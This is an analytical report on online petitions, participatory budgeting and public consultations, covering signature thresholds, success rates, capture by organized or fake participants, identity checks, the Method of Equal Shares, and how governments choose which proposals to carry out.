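The UK has tried several thresholds, all far lower than Madrid's relative to population. When the government opened its first petition site in 2006, it promised an official response to petitions with 500 signatures. The site that replaced it in 2011 raised the threshold for a response to 10,000, and the prime minister, David Cameron, promised a parliamentary debate at 100,000, according to *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (2014). 10,000 signatures is 0.015% of a population of about 65 million.

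Most petitions still fail. *Petition Growth and Success Rates* (2013) gives the figures for the first site. *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2013) gives those for 2011–2013, and *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (Vidgen and Yasseri, 2019) gives those for 2015–2017.

| Site | Supporters needed | Share of published proposals that got there |
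|---|---|---|
| Decide Madrid, 2015–2021 | 1% of residents over 16 | 0.007% |
| Finland, 2012–2022 | 50,000 | about 5% |
| UK, first site | 500 | 6% |
| UK, 2011–2013 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| UK, 2011–2013 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| UK, 2015–2017 | 10,000 | 4.4% |
| UK, 2015–2017 | 100,000 | 0.6% |

The last two rows overstate petitions' success because they leave out petitions that never appeared on the site. People submitted 31,173 petitions in 2015–2017, and the site accepted 10,950 and rejected the other 65%. Of all petitions submitted, 1.6% reached 10,000 signatures and 0.2% reached 100,000.

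Even among published petitions, the share reaching 10,000 signatures was about six times as high in 2015–2017 as in 2011–2013. The later site had roughly half as many petitions and more than four times as many signatures, so the average petition had nearly eight times as many. Strict rejection may have helped by concentrating people's attention on fewer petitions. The later period also included the Brexit referendum and the election of Donald Trump. The ten most popular petitions took 30% of all signatures, while 64% of published petitions had fewer than 100.

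Whether a petition will succeed is usually clear within a day. Yasseri and colleagues recorded the signatures on 19,789 petitions every hour for 18 months. Half never got more than one signature. To have 100,000 signatures after three months, a petition needed, on average, 3,000 in its first ten hours. The first site had a much lower threshold but showed the same pattern, with 230 of its 534 successful petitions reaching 500 signatures on the day they opened.

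The researchers describe this growth with a simple equation:

N(t + 1) = N(t) × (1 + μ × r(t))

N(t) is the number of signatures after t hours. The factor μ is a petition's own appeal, and r(t) is how well the site as a whole spreads petitions that have been up for t hours. A petition with 1,000 signatures gains 500 in the next hour if μ × r(t) is 0.5, but only one if the product is 0.001. In the UK data, r(t) fell to 0.1% within ten hours. About half of visitors came from Facebook or Twitter, where a post soon disappears under newer ones.

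This doesn't prove that a good first day causes success, since a petition that many people agree with will do well on its first day and afterwards. But it suggests that Madrid's twelve months do little for most proposals. Yasseri and colleagues conclude that shorter deadlines might produce similar results and leave fewer inactive petitions on the site. Aragón and colleagues want proposals to stay visible for longer. A site could follow both recommendations by keeping fewer proposals open and showing each to more people, but extending the deadline alone would do neither.

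In both UK periods, fewer petitions than expected went far beyond the number of signatures they needed, perhaps because organizers stop campaigning once they reach it. A petition with 10,200 signatures may therefore have had many more potential supporters.

### Lower thresholds, merging and early answers

Lowering the threshold would by itself help less than one might expect. Madrid's users gave enough supports in 2020 for at most six proposals to reach a threshold of 5,000, or 32 to reach a threshold of 1,000. The figure of 32 assumes that each proposal got exactly 1,000 supports, so fewer would have passed in practice. On the UK's first site, even a threshold of 500 stopped 94% of petitions.

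The council could instead answer a fixed number of the most popular proposals, however many supports they have. In Reykjavik the mayor's office has committed to reviewing the top five every month. Noveck and colleagues credit this commitment for the 20–25% of the population who take part there, though they don't show that it is the cause. Such a rule still works when participation falls, since there is always a top five.

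newDemocracy's *Madrid City Council Process Advice* (2018), from an Australian foundation, told Madrid that collecting the required signatures was too difficult. The foundation designed a citizens' panel that would review the top 40 proposals at each meeting, as set out in its *Consejo Ciudadano de la Ciudad de Madrid Asesoramiento en Diseño Operacional* (2018). Madrid did try a citizens' assembly in 2019 and abolished it after one meeting.

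Software could reduce the number of duplicates. In *Citizen Participation and Machine Learning for a Better Democracy*, Arana-Catania, Van Lier and colleagues (2021) used Decide Madrid as a test case for tools that suggest proposals to users and help them combine their own. *Evaluating the application of NLP tools in mainstream participatory budgeting processes* (2021) describes a related project for Scotland, in which software identifies each proposal's topics from its words and then measures how similar any two proposals are. When a user opens a proposal, the site can list the most similar ones.

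A tool that finds similar proposals is best used before someone posts, when the site can offer an existing proposal to support instead. Merging proposals later is riskier, because two proposals about the garbage tax can share most of their words but have opposite aims. Someone has to check each merge, and the people who posted the proposals should have to agree to it.

Early feedback would save people from campaigning for proposals that can't be adopted. On Mudamos, the Brazilian site for citizens' bills, volunteer lawyers check each bill before it is published and reject those that don't meet the constitution's requirements. Noveck and colleagues suggest that Madrid could limit its lawyers' work by reviewing only proposals that reach 5,000 supports. At 2020 levels, the lawyers would have reviewed six proposals at most, and possibly none. A threshold of a few hundred supports would be more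 useful, but the city would then need more lawyers.

Madrid has made some changes since 2022, mostly to how it sorts and answers proposals. *End of Commitment Report*, González Ruiz and Suso Araico's evaluation of the city's 2022–2023 promises, describes a redesigned website, a chatbot and DecideML, a system that uses machine learning to sort proposals by subject and send them to the right department. The aim is to reply regularly to the most supported proposals. The city council (Ayuntamiento de Madrid) dates the use of DecideML to December 2022. Its 2023 description of the platform also mentions a new feature that tells residents what departments have done in response to their requests.

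These changes address the lack of feedback, but proposals still need enough supporters to reach a vote. González Ruiz and Suso Araico rate several results "outstanding" but don't say how many proposals received a reply. In the city's own May 2023 survey, users gave the improved site 6.63 out of 10.

The evaluation also reports a considerable increase in activity, including on proposals. Any such increase probably came after 2022. The council had counted 29,676 proposals by the end of that year, and earlier counts imply a total of almost 29,000 a year before. That leaves about 700 for 2022, well below even the average for the previous three years.

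## How organized groups gain more than their share

Capture means that an organized group, real or fabricated, gets more influence over the result than its share of the public would give it. Madrid's threshold of about 28,000 supporters stops nearly every citizen proposal, and it would stop most pressure groups too. Capture is much easier where a few hundred votes or letters decide the result.

People use "capture" for three different things. An association may get its real members to vote. A company may pay a firm to produce public support, which the firm may invent. A public body, such as a school or town council, may compete in a process meant for residents. Signing a stranger's name without asking is fraud, but an association that brings out its members usually breaks no rule, so a remedy for the fraud may not affect it.

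### How large a bloc has to be

Suppose a city of a million people holds a participatory budget vote on 50 projects. Turnout is 3%, so 30,000 people vote, each for one project. If the votes split evenly, every project gets 600. Now suppose an association gets 601 of those voters, about 0.06% of the city, to choose its project. If the other 29,399 votes split evenly among the remaining projects, each gets just under 600, and the association's project comes first.

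Real votes don't spread evenly, so the association has to beat a project that is more popular than average. The number of votes it needs is roughly:

votes needed = k × (population × turnout × votes per person ÷ number of projects)

Here k is the rival project's vote as a multiple of the average. If the rival gets five times the average, the association needs about 3,000 votes, or 0.3% of the city. Few associations get all their members to vote, so it needs more members than votes. If one member in five votes, it needs about 3,000 members to get 601 votes and 15,000 to get 3,000. A large union or sports federation in a city that size could plausibly have that many.

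At 60% turnout, the association would need just over 12,000 votes to win an evenly split vote, instead of 601. Letting each person choose five projects also makes it harder for the association to win, because the average project gets five times as many votes but each member can still give a project only one. But two associations can then agree to vote for each other's projects.

Written consultations often attract so few people that a small group can supply most of the responses. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, yet most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments, as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. In 2024, a committee of the UK Parliament asked for evidence on a bill about tobacco and vaping and received 56 written responses. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*,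 a study of the industry's arguments, identified 31 as coming from organizations linked to tobacco or nicotine companies. A call for evidence is supposed to attract interested parties, but this one didn't require them to declare those links.

Decide Madrid's citizen proposals are a poor place to look for capture. Evaluations document inactivity there much better than organized influence. A climate coalition was behind one of the two proposals that reached the threshold, but that proposal then won a citywide vote, which is hard to call capture. *A comparative analysis of Decide Madrid and vTaiwan* (Tseng, 2020), which drew on three months inside the council's Decide Madrid team, describes "participatory power" as unevenly distributed, but unequal influence among users doesn't show that any group took over a decision. Madrid's participatory budget would be a better place to check because it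 allocates money every year. A researcher could see whether the supporters of winning projects had all registered in the same few days.

### Groups that bring their own members

Political parties bring their supporters to the polls at every election. The case for doing this is even stronger on a participation platform, because the people who turn up unprompted already differ from the public. But it can correct a result or distort it, depending on how many people a group brings in. Suppose tenants in public housing are 10% of a city but only 5 of every 100 people voting on its budget. If a tenants' association doubles their number, they become 10 of every 105 voters, close to their share of the city. If it multiplies their number by six, they become 30 of every 125, or 24%, more than twice their share.

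New York has examples of the first effect. In East Harlem, Community Voices Heard brought out far more of the poorest residents than the previous council election had. In *Beyond Inclusion*, Su (2017) credits targeted outreach across the city with bringing in young people and undocumented immigrants.

Su is less positive about what happened after they arrived. The criteria for moving proposals forward looked neutral but rewarded communities with more social or cultural capital, meaning useful contacts and familiarity with how institutions work. Quick, feasible projects won out over ones that marginalized residents needed more. Su draws on surveys, observation and interviews, including 25 she conducted herself, so she can describe the pattern but not say how many projects failed because of it. Her findings suggest that mobilizing voters is not enough, because a group must also write a proposal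 that city agencies will accept, and the groups best able to do so are often those that need the least help.

Petition campaigns also depend on organization. For *E-petitioning Parliament*, Martin (2025) interviewed 16 people behind five UK animal welfare petitions, plus six MPs and a member of the House of Lords who had supported them. The campaigners put winning over individual MPs ahead of reaching the official signature thresholds. This counts in favor of mobilization, since the campaigners worked to get Parliament to listen. But they started with unequal resources, such as money and subscriber lists, and Martin chose her cases partly to cover these differences. A charity that can email a hundred thousand subscribers on the morning its petition opens has a large advantage on a site where the first day usually decides a petition's outcome.

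Apart from the pandemic, animal rights was also the most common subject among petitions that had passed 10,000 signatures, with 83 of 786. The number of signatures doesn't show whether this is because the British care a great deal about animals or because animal charities are good at petitions.

Clark and Lomax, in *Linguistic and semantic factors in government e-petitions*, cite two findings on how a few committed people can matter. In one study, 0.1% of signers gave nearly 10% of all signatures, about a hundred times the average per person, but each of them still counted only once on any one petition. The other finding is that when the UK site began listing recent trending petitions on its home page, the daily total of signatures barely changed, but the listed petitions gained signatures at the expense of the rest. A group that can produce a burst of signatures may therefore get extra ones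 from strangers.

### Paid and invented supporters

The largest documented fraud concerned net neutrality, the US rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing the rules and received more than 22 million. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021). A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million of these, and a 19-year-old college student produced another 7.7 million, according to GovTech's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake*.

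BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes how part of the industry campaign worked. An industry group hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small advertising firm. The firm's job was to place ads and collect the names of people who agreed to send a comment. It claimed to have collected 1.5 million names, but it had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from breached data that someone had posted online and reused most of the rest from an earlier campaign.

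The attorney general found that the organizers ignored warning signs, but found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. With so many subcontractors, it could happen without their knowledge. Each company paid the next to deliver a certain number of comments, and inventing people costs less than persuading them. Three other companies, responsible for about 5.4 million comments, later agreed to pay a little over $4.4 million, or roughly 80 cents per comment. The commission repealed the rules, as it had already proposed to do, so the comments may have made no difference.

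False responses reversed the apparent majority in a 2023 UK government consultation on smoking and youth vaping, which covered possible restrictions on disposable vapes. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that the health department classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as the work of bots. In the full count, 81.3% of respondents opposed the restrictions. Without the flagged responses, 79.6% supported them, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026).

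The flagged responses were crude. All but two answered only three of the consultation's 71 questions, and none included any written text. Many were duplicates that arrived rapidly from a small number of internet addresses. The department excluded them, and the ban on disposable vapes later became law. Nobody has established who sent them, and the study doesn't identify the technology used, though the press called them AI bots. Nason Maani, one of the study's two researchers, warned that future campaigns will be harder to catch. Every figure here calls for the same caution, because documented cases include only the campaigns that somebody detected.

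Some campaigns fall between persuasion and invention. An Australian consultation on vaping drew submissions from individual e-cigarette users, and Davey (2023) reports that 26% of these submissions contained text from a template that the tobacco and vaping industry had supplied. The senders may have believed every word, but the industry would have had to declare its interest if it had written in its own name. In an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from organized campaigns, but officials could at least see that because the responses resembled each other.

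### Letters about gas heaters

AI removes that clue, because it can write each letter differently. The most closely watched case is in Southern California, although it is unclear whether anyone used AI there. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast air district considered rules to favor electric heat pumps over gas heaters and water heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 deaths. More than 20,000 comments opposed them, and the board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

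A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the comments to CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He didn't tell the newspaper who had paid for the campaign.

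The evidence doesn't fully support the headline. CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed to Takemura that the company offers it to clients for personalizing messages. He also said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If each of the 20,000 messages came from a different person, about 4% of those contacted responded. That rate is believable, since emails and texts raised voting by 4.7 percentage points in the Brazilian experiment on participatory budgeting. So this could have been an expensive campaign that drew messages from real people.

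There are also strong reasons to doubt that all the comments were genuine. Several messages came from one CiviClick email address but appeared to be from different people. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Staff then contacted 172 people whose names were on comments. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about their letters.

Three out of five is a poor basis for an estimate. Even if those five were a random sample of everyone named, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of unauthorized letters would run from about 15% to 95%. At the lower end, around 3,000 letters would be unauthorized, which is still a lot for an agency used to fewer than ten. The five probably weren't a random sample, because someone who has never heard of a letter may be more likely to answer a query about it, or more likely to ignore the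 query as spam.

The effect of the letters is equally hard to determine. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the letters almost certainly influenced the vote, and Klink claimed credit in a sponsored article. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge any such rule in court, about 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the rules' opponents were worried about cost. One member changing sides would have made a tie, and two would have reversed the result, so even a small influence could have been enough. No public evidence shows that any member changed sides because of the letters.

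The San Francisco Bay Area had a similar dispute over gas water heaters. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 of the letters urging regulators to study the costs before enforcing a rule. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when it was campaigning against the rule, though the council didn't answer questions about how it spent the money. Ten people whose names were on opposition comments said they hadn't sent them. The regulators' staff recommended delaying the rule by a year.

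Eighty-five is tiny compared with 22 million, but regulators in a local dispute expect few letters and may read them all. When two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails about a gas pipeline, the constituents who had apparently sent them had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several US communities receiving many seemingly fake comments against renewable energy. Chappell's *What the bot* describes AI bots posing as residents in a survey about the future of Perth, Australia.

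### Public bodies as contestants

Klink said almost 40 local governments had opposed the Southern California rules. The gas utility and its allies had encouraged mayors and other officials to send letters, testify and pass resolutions. These governments represented real voters, and their costs were a legitimate concern. But a mayor who claims to speak for a whole town has much more weight than a resident who writes one letter, though the town may never have discussed the rules.

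In participatory budgeting, a school would be well placed to win votes. It has a playground that needs repair, a list of parents, and daily contact with them at the gate. New York's survey suggests that schools also reach people whom other methods miss. A school's campaign can therefore make the voters more representative while giving its own project an advantage over one for people who belong to no organized group.

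Parents who win a new toilet block in a participatory vote may also be spending the neighborhood's money on something the city's education budget should already cover. Su notes that New York's process gives residents little chance to challenge the formulas behind the larger budget, so they can't easily use the process to argue that the city should pay.

There is much less evidence about schools and agencies competing in participatory budgets than about fake comments. Poland would be a good place to collect it, since dozens of its cities must hold these budgets. A first step would be to compare how many projects on school grounds won with how many were on the ballot. Agencies can also influence the result without campaigning when they judge which projects are feasible, but that is part of how the host chooses proposals.

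### Two ways to count the same votes

Some of a bloc's advantage comes from the counting rule. Suppose 100 people vote on a budget of €100,000, and every project costs €20,000. Sixty voters live in the north of the town and all support the same five northern projects. The other 40 all support the same five southern ones. If the town funds the projects with the most votes, the northern projects get 60 votes each, the southern ones get 40, and the whole budget goes to the north.

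The Method of Equal Shares starts by giving every voter an equal part of the budget, here €1,000. A project can win only if its supporters have enough money left between them to pay for it. They split the cost equally, except that anyone who has less than an equal part pays whatever they have left and the others cover the difference. In symbols, the method looks for the smallest payment q such that:

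sum over the project's supporters of min(money left, q) = cost of the project

When projects cost the same, the method buys the one with the smallest q, takes the money from its supporters, and repeats until nobody can afford anything else. In the example, the purchases go like this:

| Project bought | Each supporter pays | Left to the 60 northerners | Left to the 40 southerners |
|---|---|---|---|
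| First northern | €333 | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Second northern | €333 | €20,000 | €40,000 |
| Third northern | €333 | €0 | €40,000 |
| First southern | €500 | €0 | €20,000 |
| Second southern | €500 | €0 | €0 |

The north gets three projects and the south gets two, in proportion to their voters. The northern bloc is still the largest group, but its members can't reuse the money they spent on their three projects to win the other two.

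Project costs rarely match each group's share of the budget so neatly. If each project cost €45,000, the northerners could buy one, the southerners would be €5,000 short, and €55,000 would sit unspent. The Polish town of Wieliczka, which used the method in 2023 for a vote called Green Million, dealt with this by repeating the count. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) explains that each new count gives every voter one more unit of money, until no further project fits in the real budget. If a round overspends, the previous round's result stands. In the example, the southerners can afford a project once everyone has €1,125. The town then builds one project on each side for a total of €90,000.

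Aarau in Switzerland also used Equal Shares in 2023, to divide 50,000 Swiss francs. According to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), about 1,800 of its 22,000 residents voted on 33 projects. Equal Shares funded 17 of them, while the usual method would have funded seven that cost more on average. Every district got some of the money, which wouldn't have happened under the usual method. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) also lists Świecie in Poland, Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland as users of the method.

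Equal Shares can reject an expensive project that many voters want. Suppose half of a town's voters want a swimming pool that would take 60% of the budget. Together they control only 50%, so the pool fails unless the rule for leftover money funds it. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) applied Equal Shares to records of past votes and found that it tends to pick more projects but less popular ones, and is likely to drop some of the top four. Nelissen (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, compared the two rules on 35 budget votes and found that Equal Shares did better on every measure of fairness he used, with a slight loss in voters' total satisfaction. Both studies used ballots cast under other rules, and some people would probably vote differently if they knew Equal Shares would be applied.

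Equal Shares divides money fairly among voters, but not necessarily among residents. In the earlier example of a city of a million with 30,000 voters, a budget of €10 million would give each voter control of €333, so the association's 601 members would control about €200,000. Under the usual rule they might have won a project costing €1 million, so the method limits what a small bloc can take. But they would still control 2% of the money despite being 0.06% of the city, because at 3% turnout each voter has about 33 times as much say as they would if everyone voted.

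Equal Shares also rewards fraud more steadily, because each invented voter adds another €333 toward a project. When the most popular projects win, 200 invented voters achieve nothing if their project still finishes 300 votes short. A city that adopts Equal Shares therefore has a stronger reason to check who is voting.

### What identity checks cost

On Decide Madrid, only residents with verified accounts can support a proposal. On the UK's petition site, signers only have to confirm that they are British citizens or UK residents, give a name and email address, and click an emailed link. Clark and Lomax report that a 2016 petition about the rules for a second EU referendum gained over 4.1 million signatures this way. Clicking the link shows that someone can open the inbox, but not where they live or whether they have already signed from another one.

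An emailed confirmation link would have stopped some of the net neutrality fraud if the agency had sent it to the people whose names appeared on the comments. It wouldn't have stopped anyone who submitted stolen names with email addresses they controlled. Only a check against an official record would stop that kind of fraud, and some people can't or won't complete one.

An identity check can distort the result of a consultation as much as the fraud it prevents. Suppose 10,000 real people respond, 6,000 of them in favor, and 2,000 bots respond against. Support appears to be 50% instead of 60%. If the host then introduces an identity check that removes every bot, but 2,000 supporters give up because they lack the right document, 4,000 of the remaining 8,000 responses are in favor, which is still 50%.

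In this extreme example, everyone who leaves is on one side, but in practice the people who leave won't be a random selection either. New York lets noncitizens vote in participatory budgeting, but an undocumented immigrant has good reason to avoid showing papers to a city official. Children often have no suitable document. Bot Mutiny quotes Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos as saying that "every barrier that keeps bots out also makes it harder for real people".

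Hosts can also look for suspicious patterns afterwards, as the UK health department did. This adds no work for honest participants, but it requires a great deal of trust in the host. The department threw out three-quarters of the responses, nearly all of which opposed its own proposal. It hasn't disclosed its exact detection methods, and it refused to release the data the researchers needed to check the classification. Everything known about the flagged responses suggests that the department was right. A government could still misuse this power, so giving an independent auditor access to the records would be a sensible safeguard.

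Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, whose office hears appeals about access to environmental records, chose a milder barrier. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that the office began accepting appeals only by web form or post after staff complained about long, error-filled submissions written by AI. One official pointed out that people could paste the same text into the form, and another worried about accessibility. Each appeal already costs €50, which would make a flood of fake ones expensive, but a similar fee would keep poor residents out of a public consultation.

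How strict a check should be depends on how easily someone could fake participation and how much they would gain. An open web form on a rule worth millions to an industry needs a strict check. A paper ballot that a volunteer hands to a teenager at a street fair probably doesn't, since a cheat would have to find hundreds of people and send them to the table. None of these checks would affect the association with 601 members, because its members are real and can prove who they are.

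## How authorities choose among proposals and what gets carried out

A proposal that wins its vote still needs the host to accept it and carry it out, and most platforms don't require the host to do either. Many people who run or study civic participation suspect that hosts often cherry-pick, carrying out the proposals they already favor or find easy and dropping the rest. Checking this would require following hundreds of ordinary proposals for years, which hardly anyone has done.

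### What Spanish councils did with 611 proposals

In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) followed 611 proposals from 39 processes that Spanish councils ran between 2007 and 2011, before Decide Madrid existed. They selected the processes at random, balancing the sample by region, town size, type of process and past experience, and took up to 20 proposals from each. In 2014 they searched official records, news reports and participants' blogs, and held 162 interviews, to find out what happened to each proposal. The random selection is a great strength because researchers on participation usually study famous successes.

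If a council accepted a proposal but did nothing about it, the researchers recorded it as rejected. They used a middle category for proposals that the council changed or only partly carried out, for example by building something in a different part of town or running a weekday activity only at weekends.

The researchers excluded proposals whose outcome was missing or disputed, which left 555. Councils had fully carried out 36% of these, and the rest split almost equally between the middle category and rejection. The council had fully carried out every proposal in four of the 39 processes and none in three. In the other 32, it had fully carried out some proposals but not others, so it could have cherry-picked.

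The 36% rate is not directly comparable with the result at Decide Madrid, where only one of more than 28,000 proposals had become policy by 2022. The 555 proposals behind the 36% were already the official results of a process, so the rate covers only the host's decision and implementation. Most were also modest ideas, such as resurfacing a street or running an awareness campaign.

The researchers then estimated how a proposal's chances changed with each characteristic, holding the others constant. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

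| Proposal or process | Rejected | Changed or partly carried out | Fully carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges existing policy | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| Doesn't challenge existing policy | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| High cost | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Low cost | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| No outside funding | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Outside funding | 21% | 31% | 49% |
| Politicians and officials both support it | 20% | 34% | 46% |
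| Only one or neither supports it | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Participatory budgeting | 19% | 30% | 51% |
| Other processes | 36% | 34% | 30% |

These estimates come from an ordered logistic regression, a method for outcomes that run from worse to better. It gives every proposal a score, and a higher score shifts the odds away from rejection and toward full implementation. The part of the score that depends on the proposal itself is:

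score = 1.63 × internal support + 0.99 × outside funding − 0.90 × challenge − 1.47 × cost

Internal support is 1 if the governing politicians and the responsible officials both strongly back the proposal, and 0 otherwise. Outside funding and challenge to existing policy are also either 1 or 0, while cost runs from 0 (free) to 1 (high). A free proposal that challenges existing policy but has internal support scores 0.73, which is better than the 0 for a free proposal with neither challenge nor support. If the supported proposal is expensive, its score falls to −0.74. Outside funding, such as money from a regional government, makes up for about two-thirds of the disadvantage of a high cost.

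Proposals were also more likely to be fully implemented when the council had provided facilitators, outside consultants and good information. The estimated chance was 45% with all three and 24% with none. The town's size, income and experience with participation made no detectable difference, and neither did the governing party's ideology. But the sample covered only 25 towns, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

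### Proposals the host had already planned

Cherry-picking would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show why each proposal succeeded or failed. The interviews took place years after the events, and an official asked in 2014 about a playground the council had since built might well remember having supported it all along. Font and colleagues concede that their measure may overstate internal support, and that relying on council staff may have made the results look too good. At least part of participatory budgeting's advantage arises because officials usually check those projects for cost and legality before anyone votes.

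The bigger problem is that a council may carry out a proposal it would have carried out anyway. If a resident proposes resurfacing a street that the council has already scheduled for resurfacing, the proposal counts as a full success even though participation changed nothing. Font and colleagues think this probably applies to many of the successes, but they can't tell from their data how many.

Julien Vrydagh describes his method for checking this in a chapter of *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations* (2023), edited by Jacquet, Ryan and van der Does. In 2015 the education minister of Flanders, in Belgium, asked a panel of 24 parents for ideas on reforming high schools. Vrydagh split their report into 148 ideas. He looked for each one in the government's plans from before the panel met and in 21 legal documents that the minister adopted between 2016 and 2019.

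The minister fully adopted 31 of the 148 ideas and partly adopted 26. Her plans already contained 35 of the ideas, and she fully adopted 17 of these (49%). Another 86 ideas were new to the plans, and she fully adopted nine of them (10%). The remaining 27 added to her plans or contradicted them, and she fully adopted five. She therefore fully adopted only 14 ideas (about 9% of the 148) that were not already in her plans, and partly adopted another 18.

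Even 14 may be too many, because a lobby group or a civil servant could have suggested the same thing. The president of the largest Flemish education union also said that some of the parents' ideas came word for word from the experts advising the panel. But some ideas may have influenced schools without appearing in a legal document.

This was one small panel, and nobody has checked the Spanish proposals in the same way. If about half of the Spanish successes had also been in the councils' plans, participation would have led to the full implementation of 18% of proposals instead of 36%.

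### What happened to 460 UK petitions

UK petitions are easier to trace, because the government must reply in writing to any that reaches 10,000 signatures. A researcher and three doctoral students coded all 460 petitions that reached that threshold between June 2017 and November 2019. They compared each request with the Conservative Party's 2017 manifesto and the government's reply, then searched laws, official reports and news coverage up to the end of 2022 to see whether the petitioners had got what they wanted. Two people coded every petition separately, and the whole group had to agree on the final verdict.

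Among petitions with at least 10,000 signatures, 22% got what they asked for. The success rate was 22% for those with 10,000 to 99,999 signatures and 20% for those with 100,000 or more, which Parliament considers for a debate. Only 76 petitions were in the larger group, so the comparison is imprecise. By a standard calculation, passing 100,000 signatures could lower the success rate by as much as about 12 percentage points or raise it by as much as about 8, which rules out a large advantage. Because the study left out petitions with fewer than 10,000 signatures, it doesn't show whether reaching that number helps.

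Success depended much more on whether a petition defended current policy or sought to change it. About 52% of the petitions defending current policy succeeded, against 19% of those seeking change. Only 33 petitions defended current policy, but even allowing for chance, their true success rate was probably at least 35%. When people petitioned on both sides of the same question, such as whether to ban driven grouse shooting, the side that wanted no change usually won.

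Part of this advantage comes from the definition of success. A petition to keep a law succeeds if the government does nothing, and governments take no action on most issues. Even a petition against a plan that no minister intended to carry out could count as a success.

The position of the ruling party made the biggest difference:

| Position on the request | Success with 10,000–99,999 signatures | Success with 100,000 or more |
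|---|---|---|
| Manifesto and government both in favor | about 79% | about 64% |
| Manifesto in favor, government's reply against | about 21% | 0% |
| Manifesto and government both against | 7–8% | 7–8% |
| Not in manifesto, government's reply against | 2% (3 of 141) | 0% (0 of 20) |

In a regression, the odds of success were about 35 times as high for petitions the government supported in its reply as for those it opposed. The ratio of their probabilities of success is smaller. For example, if 10% of opposed petitions succeeded (odds of 1 to 9), supported petitions would have odds of 35 to 9, or a success rate of about 80%, which is about eight times as high.

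The result is also close to circular, because the government's reply often announces what it's going to do. A minister who writes "we will bring forward legislation" and then does so has kept a promise, and the petition may have had no part in it. The researcher argues that petitions prompt governments to act on their own manifestos, since many manifesto promises go unfulfilled even with a petition behind them. Testing this would require the success rate of similar promises that nobody petitioned about, which the study doesn't provide.

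### The petition against digital ID

In September 2025 the UK's prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a national digital ID, which employers would have to check before hiring anyone. A petition against it on the UK Parliament's website, *Do not introduce Digital ID cards* (2025), collected 2,984,193 signatures, equal to about 4% of the population and 30 times the number needed for Parliament to consider a debate. The government replied on October 2 that it would introduce digital ID anyway.

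MPs debated the petition on December 8. Robbie Moore, who opened the debate for the Petitions Committee, called the petition the fourth most signed in the system's history. MPs can't call a vote on the topic in a debate of this kind, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital ID Debate* (2025). The government went on building the scheme. On June 10, 2026, it announced in the Cabinet Office's *Business and civil society leaders brought together to help build digital ID* (2026) that it was bringing in senior figures from business and civil society to help deliver the scheme.

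Andy Burnham, who was about to succeed Starmer as prime minister, scrapped the scheme less than six weeks later. His spokesperson said that the time and money would go where people needed them more, such as the cost of living, as reported in New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). The scheme was projected to cost £1.8 billion over three years. SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) reports that the savings would help pay for a tax cut on household electricity bills, though it was unclear whether the government had ever fully funded the scheme.

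The government has dropped the national ID system it planned, which the petitioners had asked it not to introduce, but other forms of digital identity remain. Employers must still check that new staff have the right to work. In September, *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* (Burt, 2026) reported that identity checks by certified private companies were close to becoming mandatory and that the debate over a government digital wallet continued.

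By the standard used for the 460 petitions, this is a success for the side defending current policy. It is much less clear whether the petition caused it. Starmer's government kept the scheme for nine months after the petition had passed every threshold, and the scheme was dropped only when Burnham replaced him as prime minister. Burnham's stated reason was the cost of living. The country had also abandoned an earlier ID card scheme from the 2000s, so opposition to the idea is much older than this petition. Still, nearly three million signatures are a clear sign that a policy is unpopular, and a new leader looking for money and goodwill would have noticed. The petition probably made the scheme easier to drop.

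### The case for letting officials choose

Hosts have good reasons not to carry out everything they receive. Some proposals are unlawful or unaffordable, and others need powers that a different authority holds. Madrid's voters, for example, approved a single transport ticket that the city couldn't create alone. Vrydagh adds that citizens' ideas can be too vague to act on or contradict each other. Officials also have limited time and inherit commitments from earlier governments.

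Authorities can also point out that they were elected. Spanish law allows only elected councillors to make binding local decisions, and voters can remove them. The people who submit and sign proposals are few and unrepresentative, and some belong to organized groups. If a council automatically carried out every winning proposal, an association with 601 voters could decide how to spend public money. UK MPs have told researchers they have a related worry, that petitions could fill Parliament's time with urgent but less important subjects.

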